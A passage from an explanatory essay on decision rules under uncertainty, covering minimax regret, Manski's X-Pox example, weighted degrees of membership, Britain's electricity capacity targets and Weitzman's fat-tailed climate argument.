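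Manski's best-known illustration is an invented disease, X-Pox. Everyone catches it, and untreated patients always die. Researchers have two treatments and know that exactly one works, but they don't know which. Taking both is fatal, and there is no time for a trial. A health agency can give everyone the same treatment, in which case everyone lives or everyone dies, or it can give each treatment to half the population and be certain that half will survive.

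Both worst-case rules favour the equal split. If a share q receives B, the survival rate is q in one state and 1 − q in the other, and the lower of the two is highest when q is one half. The corresponding regrets are 1 − q and q, so the larger regret is also lowest at one half. The rules agree because the best achievable result in both states is that everyone survives.

To separate them, suppose that A is an established treatment known to save 40 per cent of patients, while B is new and saves either everyone or no one:

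| Plan | Survival if B works | Survival if B fails | Largest regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets A | 40% | 40% | 60 |
| Everyone gets B | 100% | 0% | 40 |
| 60% get B, 40% get A | 76% | 16% | 24 |

Under maximin everyone gets A, whereas under minimax regret 60 per cent of patients get B. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, defends minimax regret because a choice with small maximum regret is close to the best available whatever the truth is. He also sees no intrinsic reason to put the burden of proof on a new treatment, as drug regulators do. But here survival could fall 24 percentage points short of the best choice, which is not very close, and guaranteed survival drops from 40 per cent to 16. Dividing patients limits the shortfall from the best choice, but more of them could die than if everyone got A.

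The share also depends on how the agency values lives saved. Manski (2005), in *Fractional Treatment Rules for Social Diversification of Indivisible Private Risks*, lets welfare rise less than proportionally with survival, so each further death matters more when fewer people survive. If welfare is the logarithm of the survival rate, the share receiving B in the table falls from 60 to 37.5 per cent, and at least a quarter of the population survives. He proves that, under a mild continuity condition, minimax regret still divides patients between two undominated treatments with this measure of welfare, though the result can fail with three treatments.

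An earlier version of X-Pox in the same paper includes the probabilities that each treatment works, 0.3 for a and 0.7 for b. Patients choosing for themselves would all take b, leaving a 30 per cent chance that everyone dies. A planner maximising expected survivors would also give everyone b, but one maximising the expected logarithm of survival would give b to 70 per cent of patients and a to the rest. Each patient can take only one treatment, so only the community can spread this risk.

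Trial data complicate the advice. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2024) studies a policy maker whose evidence comes from elsewhere, such as trials in other countries. Under maximin, the policy maker keeps the existing policy whatever the trials find, much as Savage's owner throws away the ladder. When the evidence leaves a wide enough range of possible effects, infinitely many decision procedures minimise maximum regret, and they can lead to quite different policies on the same data. All of them randomise for at least some results. The paper proposes using the one that randomises least often, which is a sensible tie-breaker but doesn't follow from minimax regret itself.

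### Treating equals unequally

Dividing X-Pox patients between treatments means treating people differently when the agency can't tell them apart, and half of them die as a result. This seems to violate the principle of equal treatment of equals. Manski replies that a lottery treats people equally beforehand, because everyone has the same chance of getting each treatment, though not afterwards. Democracies already accept this in random tax audits, jury service and draft lotteries, and doctors accept it in randomised trials when they don't know which treatment is better.

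The precedents show that unequal results can be tolerable, but not that a community must prefer the certain death of half its members to an even chance that everyone lives. Manski himself thinks one can reasonably argue for either. His case is much stronger when patients fall ill in two waves, because splitting the first wave between the treatments reveals which one works, and everyone in the second wave survives.

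Manski extends the idea to outcomes that take years to observe. Suppose pupils in a school district complete 2.7 years of high school on average, and nobody knows what a new summer programme would do, so the average under the programme could be anything from 0 to 4. Under the minimax-regret rule, the district assigns (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5 per cent, of pupils to the programme. A year later, 90 per cent of the pupils in the programme have completed their first year, so its average must lie between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share for the next group rises to 40 per cent. In Manski's scenario the share then rises to 50, 70 and finally 100 per cent, and no group has to accept a worse choice for the sake of later ones. This requires that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Manski notes that a government can't learn about carbon emissions this way, because everyone shares one climate.

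### Degrees of membership

The X-Pox agency knows that exactly one treatment works. A real agency might discover that neither does, or that the survivors relapse a year later. Dominitz and Manski earlier advised drawing up a "realistic" list of states, neither overconfident nor nihilistic. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), they concede that this advice was too vague to act on. They blame the all-or-nothing view of possibility in standard theory, in which a state is either on the list or ignored.

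One approach gives each state s a degree of membership μ(s), from 0 for an impossible state to 1 for one that belongs fully on the list. The term comes from fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965. The residual state, r, can also have a degree of membership. If every μ(s) is 0 or 1 and μ(r) is 0, the result is the standard theory.

Degrees of membership differ from probabilities. The chooser can change one degree of membership and leave the rest alone, whereas probabilities must add up to one, so raising one means lowering others. Assigning probabilities also assumes that the truth is on the list, while degrees of membership express doubt about the list itself. Dominitz and Manski mention a study of American monetary policy from 1960 onwards that assigned a prior probability of 0.01 to each of two economic models that nobody had yet developed. They argue that such models belonged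 in the residual state.

They suggest three properties that a reasonable rule should have:

- If one option is at least as good as another in every state with positive membership, and better in at least one, the rule ranks it at least as high.
- Payoffs in states with zero membership make no difference.
- If the rule picks an option that would be best if state t were true, it still picks an option that is best in t when the membership of t rises and nothing else changes.

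Weighted minimax regret multiplies each regret by the state's degree of membership:

minimise over c: the maximum over s of μ(s) · [ best payoff available in s − w(c, s) ].

It has all three properties. Multiplying by a weight never reverses the order of two regrets within a state, so a dominating option still dominates. A state with zero membership contributes a regret of zero, which can't exceed any other regret. The third property holds because an option that is best in t has zero regret there. Raising the membership of t therefore leaves that option's score unchanged, and it can worsen but never improve the scores of options that are not best in t.

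Weighted maximin, which ranks options by their lowest value of μ(s) · w(c, s), can fail the second and third. If all payoffs are positive, a state with zero membership turns every option's lowest value into zero, and the rule is silent. For the third property, take two options:

| Payoff | State s | State t |
|---|---|---|
| Option c | 5 | 8 |
| Option d | 10 | 6 |

Let μ(s) be 1 and μ(t) be 0.5. The lowest weighted payoffs are 4 for c and 3 for d, so the rule picks c. If μ(t) rises to 1, the lowest payoffs become 5 for c and 6 for d, and the rule picks d. Giving t more weight has therefore moved the choice away from c, the better option in t.

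Dominitz and Manski state their counterexample for negative payoffs, but its inequalities require positive ones. When all payoffs are negative, both failures disappear. This is only a limited defense of weighted maximin, because the zero point of a payoff scale is usually arbitrary. Subtracting 11 from every number in the table doesn't change how the options compare, but with μ(t) at 0.5 it makes the rule pick d instead of c. Regret doesn't have this problem because it is always measured against the best available choice.

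Dominitz and Manski also apply weights to expected value, summing μ(s) · w(c, s) over the states. This rule has all three properties. But if the weights have a finite total, dividing them by it turns them into ordinary probabilities, so the new concept changes little for expected value.

### Surveillance or surgery

Their clinical example is a choice between surveillance and aggressive treatment for a patient who may be ill. Suppose surveillance is worth 1 if the patient is healthy and 0 if ill, and aggressive treatment, such as removing a tumour that may be malignant, is worth 0.8 either way. If the chance of illness is p, surveillance is worth 1 − p on average, so it is better when p is below 0.2.

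The clinician doesn't know p. Suppose studies suggest four possible values: 5, 15, 25 and 45 per cent. The regret from surveillance is largest at 45 per cent, where it is 0.25, and the regret from surgery is largest at 5 per cent, where it is 0.15. Under ordinary minimax regret, surgery is therefore the better choice. But if the 45 per cent figure comes from one small, old study, the clinician might give it a membership of 0.4 and the others 1. The largest weighted regret from surveillance then falls to 0.1, below the 0.15 for surgery, so surveillance becomes the better choice. Surgery is better again if the membership of the 45 per cent figure exceeds 0.6.

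So the choice depends on whether the doubtful study is given a 0.4 or a 0.7, and it is hard to say what would make either number right. Someone who claims a probability of 0.4 can at least say which bets they would take. We could give a membership of 0.4 a comparable meaning by counting a regret of 100 in that state as much as a regret of 40 in a state that belongs fully on the list. A clinician could judge whether those two regrets should count equally, but two careful clinicians might disagree.

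Dominitz and Manski say that specifying the weights takes clinical judgement. They suspect that clinicians rarely consider every chance of illness from 0 to 100 per cent equally possible, although standard confidence intervals start from that whole range. The role of new data is also unsettled. A clinician using weighted expected value can update the weights much as a Bayesian updates probabilities, but one using weighted minimax regret commits to a procedure before seeing the data and does not change the weights afterwards. Dominitz and Manski plan to ask real decision makers for their degrees of membership and study how they use those degrees.

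### Bounding the residual state

The residual state is harder to handle because its payoffs are, by definition, unknown. Dominitz and Manski therefore ask the decision maker only for limits on how much better or worse one option could be than another if the true state is not on the list.

Suppose a hospital must choose between an old, well-understood drug and a new one. In the listed states, all with full membership, the new drug saves up to 30 more lives per 1,000 patients or costs up to 10. On the list alone, minimax regret favours the new drug, with a largest regret of 10 against 30. Now suppose that in the residual state the old drug is never worse than the new one and could be better by as much as δ lives. The old drug wins when

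μ(r) · δ ≥ 30,

where 30 is its own largest regret in the listed states.

| Most extra deaths from the new drug in the residual state (δ) | Membership of the residual state at which the old drug wins |
|---|---|
| 20 | Never |
| 50 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

This is how Dominitz and Manski interpret the precautionary principle. The possibility of unpleasant surprises from the other option justifies choosing the well-understood one only if the worst surprise, multiplied by its weight, exceeds the benefits given up. Gardiner's version of the principle either applies or doesn't, whereas here the case for caution grows with δ and μ(r). If the hospital can divide its patients between the treatments, the share given the new drug falls gradually as δ or μ(r) rises. With δ at 200, half the patients get the new drug when μ(r) is 0.15 and a fifth get it when μ(r) is 0.6.

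Weighted expected value is less decisive. Suppose the new drug saves 30 more lives than the old one in one listed state and 10 fewer in the other, which puts it ahead by 20 in total. If it could cause anywhere from 0 to 200 extra deaths in the residual state, the rule favors the new drug when μ(r) is at most 0.1 and can't rank the two when μ(r) is higher. The rule favors the old drug only if the new one is certain to do substantial harm in the residual state. If the new drug is certain to cause at least 50 extra deaths there, for example, the rule favors the old drug when μ(r) is 0.4 or more.

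Deaths have a natural limit, since no drug can kill more than 1,000 of 1,000 patients. The national records also gave a range only because outcomes are limited; otherwise, the missing ones could have moved the average anywhere. A tighter bound would require evidence about how the drug works or how soon doctors could withdraw it. The weight is harder to choose. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that a decision maker may struggle to give the residual state a degree of membership, and hardly anyone could justify 0.15 over 0.03. The condition is probably more useful for calculating how large μ(r) · δ must be to justify keeping the old drug. Here it must reach 30, and the hospital can then ask whether anyone can make a case for a product that large.

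If no bound on δ is credible, the old drug wins for any positive μ(r), even one in a billion, just as the bounded-loss system won when L had no ceiling. This result also assumes that only the new drug can fail unexpectedly. An old drug can too, for instance if the disease becomes resistant to it. Suppose each drug could be worse than the other by up to 200 lives in the residual state. Once μ(r) reaches 0.15, both have the same largest regret and the rule can't choose between them, though a hospital that can divide its patients would give each drug to half of them. The precautionary argument therefore needs evidence that one option is better understood than the other, and a general fear of the unknown isn't such evidence.

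Other economists still use probabilities for unforeseen outcomes. In 1999, in work on incomplete contracts, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole proposed assigning a probability to unforeseen contingencies and a distribution to the payoffs in them. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø have studied how beliefs should change when someone discovers a possibility they had never considered. In their theory of "reverse Bayesianism", the probabilities of the old states shrink in proportion to make room for the new one, so their relative likelihoods stay the same. Suppose the X-Pox researchers give the two treatments probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 of working, then realise that both might fail and give that a probability of 0.2. The first two probabilities become 0.56 and 0.24. With degrees of membership, the researchers would add a weight for the new state and leave the other weights unchanged.

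In later work, Karni and Vierø let the chooser anticipate such discoveries by assigning a probability to meeting a consequence nobody can yet describe, and a utility to that consequence. A hospital would then need a single number for how bad the unknown consequence is, whereas Dominitz and Manski ask only for a range. Reverse Bayesianism fixes only the relative probabilities of the old states, so the researchers still have to use their judgement to set the 0.2 for the new state, as they do for μ(r).

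## Buying electricity capacity in Great Britain

Dominitz and Manski have not yet tested their weights with real decision makers, but the operator of Great Britain's electricity system has used unweighted minimax regret for more than a decade to recommend how much generating capacity the country should buy. British planners call the rule "least worst regret".

Great Britain buys electricity capacity in Capacity Market auctions, where owners of power stations, batteries and other plant bid for payments in return for being available when supply is tight. The main auction takes place about four years before the winter it covers, and a smaller one about a year before. The last unit needed to meet the capacity target sets the price (Energy UK, a trade association, 2026). If the target is too low, customers risk blackouts, and if it is too high, they pay for unneeded plant. The National Energy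 System Operator (NESO), formerly part of National Grid, recommends the targets each year. An independent Panel of Technical Experts reviews NESO's work, and a minister sets the targets.

### The cost of buying too much or too little

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, examine the calculation that National Grid published in 2015 for the winter of 2019–20. If scenario i is true, buying x megawatts costs

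C_i(x) = VOLL × EEU_i(x) + CONE × x.

VOLL, the value of lost load, is the cost to customers of each megawatt-hour they want but can't get, which National Grid put at £17,000. EEU_i(x), the expected energy unserved, is the average number of such megawatt-hours over the winter. CONE, the cost of new entry, is the cost of each extra megawatt of new capacity for that winter, which National Grid put at £49,000. Calculating the average within each scenario requires probabilities for such things as daily demand, so planners using minimax regret avoid only the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

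One more megawatt of capacity costs £49,000 a year and saves £17,000 in every hour when supply would otherwise fall short. It is worth buying if more than about 2.9 such hours (49,000/17,000) are expected each year. Britain's legal reliability standard is almost the same, at 3 hours a year.

In 2015 the planners had 19 scenarios, each with its own best amount of capacity to buy. Five were core scenarios, with different assumptions about how demand and the electricity system would develop. The other 14 were minor scenarios that covered variations such as a severe winter or low renewable output.

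Anderson and Zachary note that expected unserved energy falls roughly exponentially as capacity rises. If λ is the rate of that fall, and d is the purchase minus the best amount for the scenario, the regret (here an extra cost) works out as

R(d) = (CONE/λ) · (e^(−λd) − 1 + λd).

Suppose λ is 1 per gigawatt, so that each extra gigawatt cuts the expected unserved energy by 63 per cent. The regrets are then:

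| Distance from the best amount | Regret from buying too much | Regret from buying too little |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | £18 million | £35 million |
| 2 GW | £56 million | £215 million |
| 3 GW | £100 million | £788 million |
| 4 GW | £148 million | £2,430 million |

A surplus gigawatt never costs more than the £49 million paid for it, whereas the cost of a shortage soon multiplies.

### Two scenarios out of nineteen

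Minimax regret across all 19 scenarios gave a recommendation of 47.8 GW. Anderson and Zachary found that this figure depended only on the scenarios with the greatest and least need for capacity, both of which were minor. The planners could have revised all five core scenarios without changing the recommendation, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

Each scenario's regret, plotted against the amount of capacity bought, is a U-shaped curve that touches zero at the best purchase for that scenario. As the planners buy more, regret falls in the scenario with the greatest need and rises in the one with the least. The largest regret is smallest where these two curves cross, and regret in every other scenario is lower at that point.

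Suppose, for instance, that there are five scenarios whose best purchases are 44, 45, 46, 47 and 48 GW, with the regrets in the table above. Minimax regret recommends 46.6 GW, with a largest regret of £82 million. Changing the list has these effects:

| Change to the list | Recommended purchase |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6 GW |
| Remove the three middle scenarios | 46.6 GW |
| Raise the highest from 48 to 49 GW | 47.4 GW |
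| Lower the lowest from 44 to 43 GW | 46.4 GW |
| Remove the highest | 45.9 GW |

The highest scenario matters most because shortages are expensive. Raising it by one gigawatt adds about £39 million to the cost of capacity, even if nobody thinks the new scenario is likely.

Minimax regret is not especially cautious here. It leads to a purchase of 46.6 GW, slightly less than the 46.8 GW that would minimise expected cost if the five scenarios were equally likely. Minimising the largest cost instead of the largest regret would mean buying 48 GW, because the highest scenario is the most expensive at every level of purchase. Buying 46.6 GW would also minimise expected cost if the highest scenario had a probability of 23 per cent, the lowest 77 per cent and the other three zero, but few planners would defend those probabilities if they had to state them.

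Anderson and Zachary prove a general version of the result. If a planner must choose n quantities, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice, however many are on the list. With one quantity, two scenarios are enough. If a planner is choosing the sizes of ten transmission links and lists a thousand scenarios, at most eleven of them determine the choice. The theorem covers both minimax regret and the minimax rule for costs. It requires that any mixture of two possible plans is also possible, that there is a single best plan for any subset of the scenarios, and that the cost or regret functions are quasiconvex, meaning that a mixture of two plans never does worse in a scenario than the worse of the two.

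This is because, at the best plan, any change must increase regret in at least one of the scenarios where regret is already at its maximum. Otherwise, the planner could improve the plan. With one quantity to choose, the planner can only raise or lower it, so two scenarios are enough, one where raising it increases regret and one where lowering it does. With n quantities, the plan can change in infinitely many directions, but a theorem by Constantin Carathéodory shows that n + 1 scenarios are enough to ensure that any change increases regret in at least one of them.

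Yes-or-no decisions don't satisfy the conditions, because a project can't be half built. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects and five scenarios in which all five scenarios affect the recommendation, more than the theorem would allow. With the full list, minimax regret recommends building nothing. Dropping one scenario changes the recommendation to all three projects, and dropping any of the others leads to some other selection. The recommendation is therefore at least as sensitive to the choice of scenarios as it is when the theorem applies.

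The planners therefore still have to argue about likelihood. Someone who would have disputed a 5 per cent chance of a very severe winter can instead dispute whether to include such a winter in the list of scenarios. Anderson and Zachary conclude that choosing the extreme scenarios largely replaces the problem of choosing probabilities, and can be just as arbitrary. They presented their analysis to National Grid, which tested the choice of scenarios at length in 2017 and found that year's recommendation robust. In 2021 the expert panel was still worried about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

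The operator also has a reason to prefer severe scenarios, because it would share the blame for a blackout but pays nothing for surplus capacity (Panel of Technical Experts, 2026). The panel has no evidence that the operator has substantially exploited its position. Still, whoever chooses the highest scenario has a large influence on the target, so this scenario deserves more scrutiny than all the others combined.

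Anderson and Zachary's remedy is to limit the probabilities. The planner attaches extreme scenarios to each core scenario, requires each extreme to be no more probable than its core, and minimises the largest expected regret over all the probabilities that remain. In the five-scenario example, if 44 GW is the extreme attached to 45 and 48 the extreme attached to 47, the recommendation becomes 46.5 GW and depends on four scenarios instead of two. But raising the highest scenario to 49 GW still adds 0.7 GW to the recommendation, compared with 0.8 before. To reduce the highest scenario's influence much further, the planner would have to judge how much less likely the extreme is than its core, and minimax regret was supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

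### How an unchosen project changes the choice

National Grid has also used minimax regret to decide which projects to start when reinforcing the transmission network. Here menu dependence becomes a practical problem. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner can build any combination of three projects, and their net benefits add up:

| Net benefit | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
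|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Project Y | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Project Z | 0 | −3 | 2 |

If only X and Y are available, the minimax regret choice is to build both, with a largest regret of 1. Building Y alone has a largest regret of 2, in scenario A. If Z is also available, the choice changes to building Y alone, even though Z is not built.

The change comes from scenario C. Adding Z raises the highest benefit available in C from 2, with Y alone, to 4, with Y and Z together, so the regret of every other plan in C rises by 2. The regret of X and Y together rises from 1 to 3. The regret of Y alone rises from 0 to 2, which is no higher than its existing regret in scenario A. Y alone now has the lower maximum regret, although neither plan's benefits have changed.

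A rival of X's owner could exploit this by proposing Z without expecting to build it. If the same firm owned X and Z, it would do better to withdraw Z. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an existing option is the single best one in at least one scenario, someone can always make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a new option with suitable costs.

Adding a decoy option can also reverse the choice between a bounded-loss system and an opaque one. In the original example, with L at 190 and no division of the work, the largest regrets were 40 for the bounded system and 200 for the opaque one. Now the opaque system's vendor offers a second product, with a payoff of 300 if it has no hidden failure and −400 if it does. The bounded system's largest regret rises to 240, because its payoff is 240 below the new product's when nothing goes wrong. The opaque system's largest regret is still 200 and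 the new product's is 410, so minimax regret now recommends the opaque system. The decoy would not change the recommendation under maximin.

Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option in each scenario instead of the best, because one extreme bid usually has little effect on a median. This is a sensible precaution when there are many bids, but it can fail when there are only two genuine options. In the example above, adding the decoy makes the opaque system the median in both states, and it wins under this rule too.

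The capacity target is harder to manipulate, because the options are amounts of capacity and no bidder can add to them. But the recommendation still depends on the range of amounts considered. If the government ruled out buying more than 47 GW in the five-scenario example, the recommendation would fall from 46.6 to 46.4 GW, even though nobody had proposed buying 47 GW. The limit makes the best available option in the highest scenario worse, which reduces the regret from buying too little.

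Anderson and Zachary also regard it as poor behaviour that the rule can justify two projects individually but not together. Suppose that each of two identical projects costs 3 in one scenario and saves 4 in another. Considered alone, each should go ahead, because the largest regret is 3 from building it and 4 from not building it. Considered together, only one should go ahead, because the largest regret is 4 from building one, 6 from building both and 8 from building neither. This seems less troubling than the case of Z, because building one project is a hedge, like giving each X-Pox treatment to half the population, and one can see that hedge only by considering the projects together.

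### What each rule gives up

Defenders of minimax regret accept menu dependence because the alternatives also have drawbacks. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, began the practice of comparing these rules by their axioms, the general conditions that each satisfies or violates. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) give two conditions on which the rules differ. Minimax regret violates "row adjunction", which says that a new option may itself become the choice but can't move the choice from one old option to another. Maximin and Hurwicz weighting violate "bonus invariance", which says that adding the same amount to every option's payoff in one state doesn't affect the choice.

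Assigning equal probabilities to all the states satisfies both conditions. But if the planner splits a state into two nearly identical ones, their combined probability is higher than the original state's. The worst-case rules don't have this problem.

| Rule | Can an unchosen option change the choice? | Can a bonus shared by all options in one state? | Can listing a state twice? |
|---|---|---|---|
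| Maximin | No | Yes | No |
| Hurwicz weighting | No | Yes | No |
| Minimax regret | Yes | No | No |
| Equal probabilities | No | No | Yes |

Bonus invariance matters a great deal in energy planning. Some British homes may switch to hydrogen heating, and Anderson and Zachary point out that the total would include the cost of the hydrogen network in some scenarios but not in others. That cost has nothing to do with how many power stations to build, and it cancels out in a regret calculation, like the tax and the bonus in Savage's coin game. Planners who minimised the largest cost instead would have to estimate it.

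Anderson and Zachary show that a planner can avoid menu dependence only by minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. Their result assumes that there are at least three options and that the planner ranks them by a continuous function of their regrets that never improves when a regret grows. Avoiding menu dependence means that changing a third option never alters the ranking of the other two. The proof starts from the fact that such a change can raise the regrets of the other two in a scenario by the same amount. If this never reverses their ranking, only the differences between their regrets matter. The planner must therefore be comparing weighted sums of regrets, and the weights act as probabilities.

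Minimax regret can also violate transitivity when the planner compares options in pairs. Suppose three options have payoffs of (0, 1, 3), (1, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 1) in three states. The first option beats the second because its largest regret is 2, compared with 3 for the second. The second beats the third, and the third beats the first, by the same margin. A planner who eliminated options one pair at a time could therefore end up with any of the three, depending on the order of the comparisons.

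Some theorists have built menu dependence into the axioms. Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, describes a chooser who anticipates regret but may also judge some states more likely than others. Minimax regret over a set of priors is a special case of this model. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses failures of menu independence to identify ambiguity. On that view, a change of choice when the menu changes is evidence that the chooser lacks settled probabilities, much as preferences between urns were for Ellsberg's subjects.

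Anderson and Zachary report that Stoye gives eight axioms that together imply minimax regret, two of which are weaker forms of menu independence. One applies when every option has the same outcome in all states, so there is no uncertainty to cause regret. The other, which is more useful to a planner, prevents a new option from changing the choice between the old ones if, in every state, some old option is at least as good as the new one.

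So a decoy works only if it would be the best option in at least one scenario. In the examples above, Z is part of the best plan in scenario C, and the wild product is the best option when there is no hidden failure. A planner can look for bids like these and demand evidence for their most favourable figures, perhaps with a financial penalty for failing to deliver. These measures don't help when the decoy is a genuine option. But a planner who learns that something much better is possible in one scenario has a new reason to worry about missing out, and defenders of minimax regret can say that the choice should reflect it. That argument is fairly convincing when nobody is influencing the planner's options, but much less so when bidders decide what those options are.

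### The risk premium

The operator, NESO, no longer relies on minimax regret alone. In 2025 it added a "risk premium" of 0.4 GW to the minimax-regret result for the auction a year ahead of the 2026/27 winter, and recommended a target of 5.8 GW (Panel of Technical Experts, 2025). It did the same in 2026, when it recommended 5.0 GW for 2027/28. In July 2026 the energy minister accepted that figure and a total of 41.4 GW for 2030/31, as Shanks (2026) told the operator in *Security of Electricity Supply*.

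The panel supported the premium both times but called it ad hoc. According to the panel, the premium was needed because NESO has been moving uncertainties out of the scenario list and into probability distributions. For example, NESO now simulates uncertain demand around a central forecast and models statistically how much contracted plant will fail to appear. The scenarios left in the minimax-regret calculation are "sparser", and on their own they would have led to a less reliable system than in earlier years. NESO added 0.4 GW to restore the previous level of reliability.

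This is unsurprising given Anderson and Zachary's theorem. In the five-scenario example, removing the highest scenario lowered the recommendation by 0.7 GW, though nothing about the electricity system had changed. The premium shows that NESO and the government had in mind a level of reliability that the rule could not provide. Once the planners correct the result to match past decisions, the recommendation depends partly on those decisions.

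A capacity of 0.4 GW is small for this market. At £49,000 a megawatt, it would cost just under £20 million a year. At the £5 a kilowatt that Energy UK reports for the year-ahead auction in March 2026, it would cost £2 million, not counting any rise in the price paid to every successful bidder. Ordinary revisions to the target can be larger than 0.4 GW. In February 2026 the energy department, DESNZ (2026), raised the 2026/27 target by 0.5 GW to 6.3 GW, partly because it expected some plants not to deliver.

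Old prices in the formula may matter more than the premium. The panel says the VOLL and CONE values are over ten years old. The four-year-ahead auction in March 2026 cleared at £27.10 a kilowatt, well below the £49 in the 2015 calculation. Using the lower figure in the five-scenario example would raise the recommendation by 0.6 GW. But the panel also says most new power stations have become much more expensive, and doubling CONE would lower the recommendation by 0.7 GW. The £17,000 VOLL figure apparently measures the cost of disconnections, whereas under British law a loss of load begins when the operator starts taking emergency measures, which may prevent any disconnections.

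Britain also buys more reliability than the legal standard requires. The standard allows 3 hours of expected shortfall a year, but planners have applied it cautiously across a range of scenarios, so the central forecast has been well below that. NESO's *Winter Outlook 2025–26* forecast less than 0.1 hours for that winter, partly because of new batteries. The panel has no authority to decide how reliable the system should be, so it has asked the government to revisit the standard so that any future premium follows from stated criteria.

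Its 2026 advice is to clarify how the method will become fully probabilistic and to consider a more formal use of "risk quantiles". A quantile here is the amount of capacity that would be enough in a chosen percentage of simulated cases. If the capacity needed in the simulations follows a bell curve with a mean of 46 GW and a standard deviation of 1 GW, covering 90 per cent of cases takes 47.3 GW and covering 95 per cent takes 47.6 GW. The government would then have to choose openly between 90 and 95 per cent. At present, much of that choice is implicit in the scenario list and the premium.

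The transition from minimax regret to expected value can also be gradual. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) applies weighted minimax regret to probability distributions instead of states. When data arrive, the method reduces the weights of distributions that made the data improbable. If recent winters were four times as probable under the lowest of the five scenarios as under the highest, the highest scenario's weight would fall to a quarter of the lowest's, and the recommendation would drop from 46.6 to 46.0 GW. The method almost always converges on expected value if the same process keeps generating the data. That condition is reasonable for the weather over a few years, but less so for electricity demand in a country that is replacing its gas boilers and petrol cars.

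Probabilistic methods have their own problems. The panel warned in 2025 that NESO might count some risks twice, and that it treated related uncertainties as independent. It also wants NESO to explain how it chooses its probability distributions, including their tails. The longest shortages would probably come from several cold, windless spells in one winter, and the panel doubts that the model's 34 years of past weather are enough to capture the worst of them. The panel would use distributions for demand, outages and weather, because there are records to estimate them from. Major failures to deliver new plant, and other structural changes without such records, could stay in the minimax-regret calculation or become separate stress tests.

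## Climate policy when the worst outcome has no known limit

British planners could estimate the cost of an electricity shortage, but nobody has a comparable figure for losing the climate that farms and cities depend on, and some economists doubt that any credible limit on that loss exists. Climate change is therefore a real example of a loss L with no agreed limit. Economists have probabilities for much of the problem, but these may not be enough to choose a policy by expected value.

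### Fat tails and climate sensitivity

The tails of a probability distribution are the parts far from its centre. On a bell curve they shrink extremely fast. The chance of exceeding the average by more than 5 standard deviations is about 1 in 3.5 million, and by more than 10, about 1 in 100 billion trillion. Under a power law, doubling the size of an event divides its probability by the same number, such as 8, however large the event is. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls a tail fat if its probabilities shrink more slowly than exponentially. Power laws have fat tails and the bell curve has thin ones.

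The main uncertainty is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Without feedbacks it would be about 1.2°C. If each degree of warming causes a further g degrees, which cause more in turn, sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − g). It is 3°C when g is 0.6, 6°C when g is 0.8 and 12°C when g is 0.9. Modest uncertainty about g therefore produces a long tail of very high sensitivities. Carbon released by warming soils might add 0.067 to g, which would raise sensitivity from 3°C to 3.6°C, or from 7°C to 11.5°C.

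Weitzman estimated a 5 per cent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7°C, based on 22 studies cited in a 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). After allowing for carbon released by warming, he put the chance of more than 10°C at 5 per cent and of more than 20°C at 1 per cent, and called these figures crude guesses. Nordhaus (2010) objects in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that Weitzman averaged the studies' upper limits instead of combining their evidence. If one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, their combined evidence is about as precise as the larger study's, and averaging their limits makes the uncertainty look many times greater. The IPCC has since narrowed its likely range from 2–4.5°C to the 2.5–4°C cited in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai 2025). But Weitzman's argument concerns the tail,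 where evidence accumulates slowly because nobody has observed such warming.

### The dismal theorem

Let C be average consumption in about two centuries, after subtracting climate damage, as a fraction of today's. Weitzman measures its worth to people, or utility, by

U(C) = C^(1 − η) / (1 − η),

where η measures aversion to risk. At η = 2, which he considers plausible, utility is −1/C, and it falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. The value of a little extra consumption is C^(−η). It is four times today's value when people have half of today's consumption, and 10,000 times when they have 1 per cent.

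The next step is to ask how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. The answer is

E[M] = β · E[C^(−η)] = β · E[e^(−ηY)],

where Y is the natural logarithm of C and β discounts the future. If Y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, this comes to β · exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.

But nobody knows s, which controls how widely outcomes spread and represents climate sensitivity in the model. Researchers have to infer it from n observations and their prior beliefs. Weitzman's prior for s is proportional to s^(−k), so a larger k makes large values of s less likely. Averaging the bell curves over every value of s that remains possible gives a Student-t distribution. It looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails instead of thin ones, and its density there is roughly proportional to the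 distance from the centre raised to the power −(n + k).

The expectation then multiplies the value of an extra unit, which grows exponentially, by a density that shrinks only as a power of the distance. Suppose η is 2 and n + k is 10. As Y goes from −5 to −10, the density falls roughly a thousandfold, while the value rises 22,000-fold. From −10 to −20, the density again falls roughly a thousandfold, but the value rises 485 million-fold. The expectation is infinite, so people should apparently give up everything they have to secure one more unit for the future.

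With more data, this result still holds but arises at lower levels of consumption. When n + k is 10, the growth in value overtakes the fall in density at about e^(−5), or 0.7 per cent, of today's consumption. When n + k is 1,000, that happens only near e^(−500) of today's consumption, a decimal with 217 zeros before the first nonzero digit. Nobody could live on so little, so the infinity then comes from meaningless levels of consumption.

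### Where to cut off the loss

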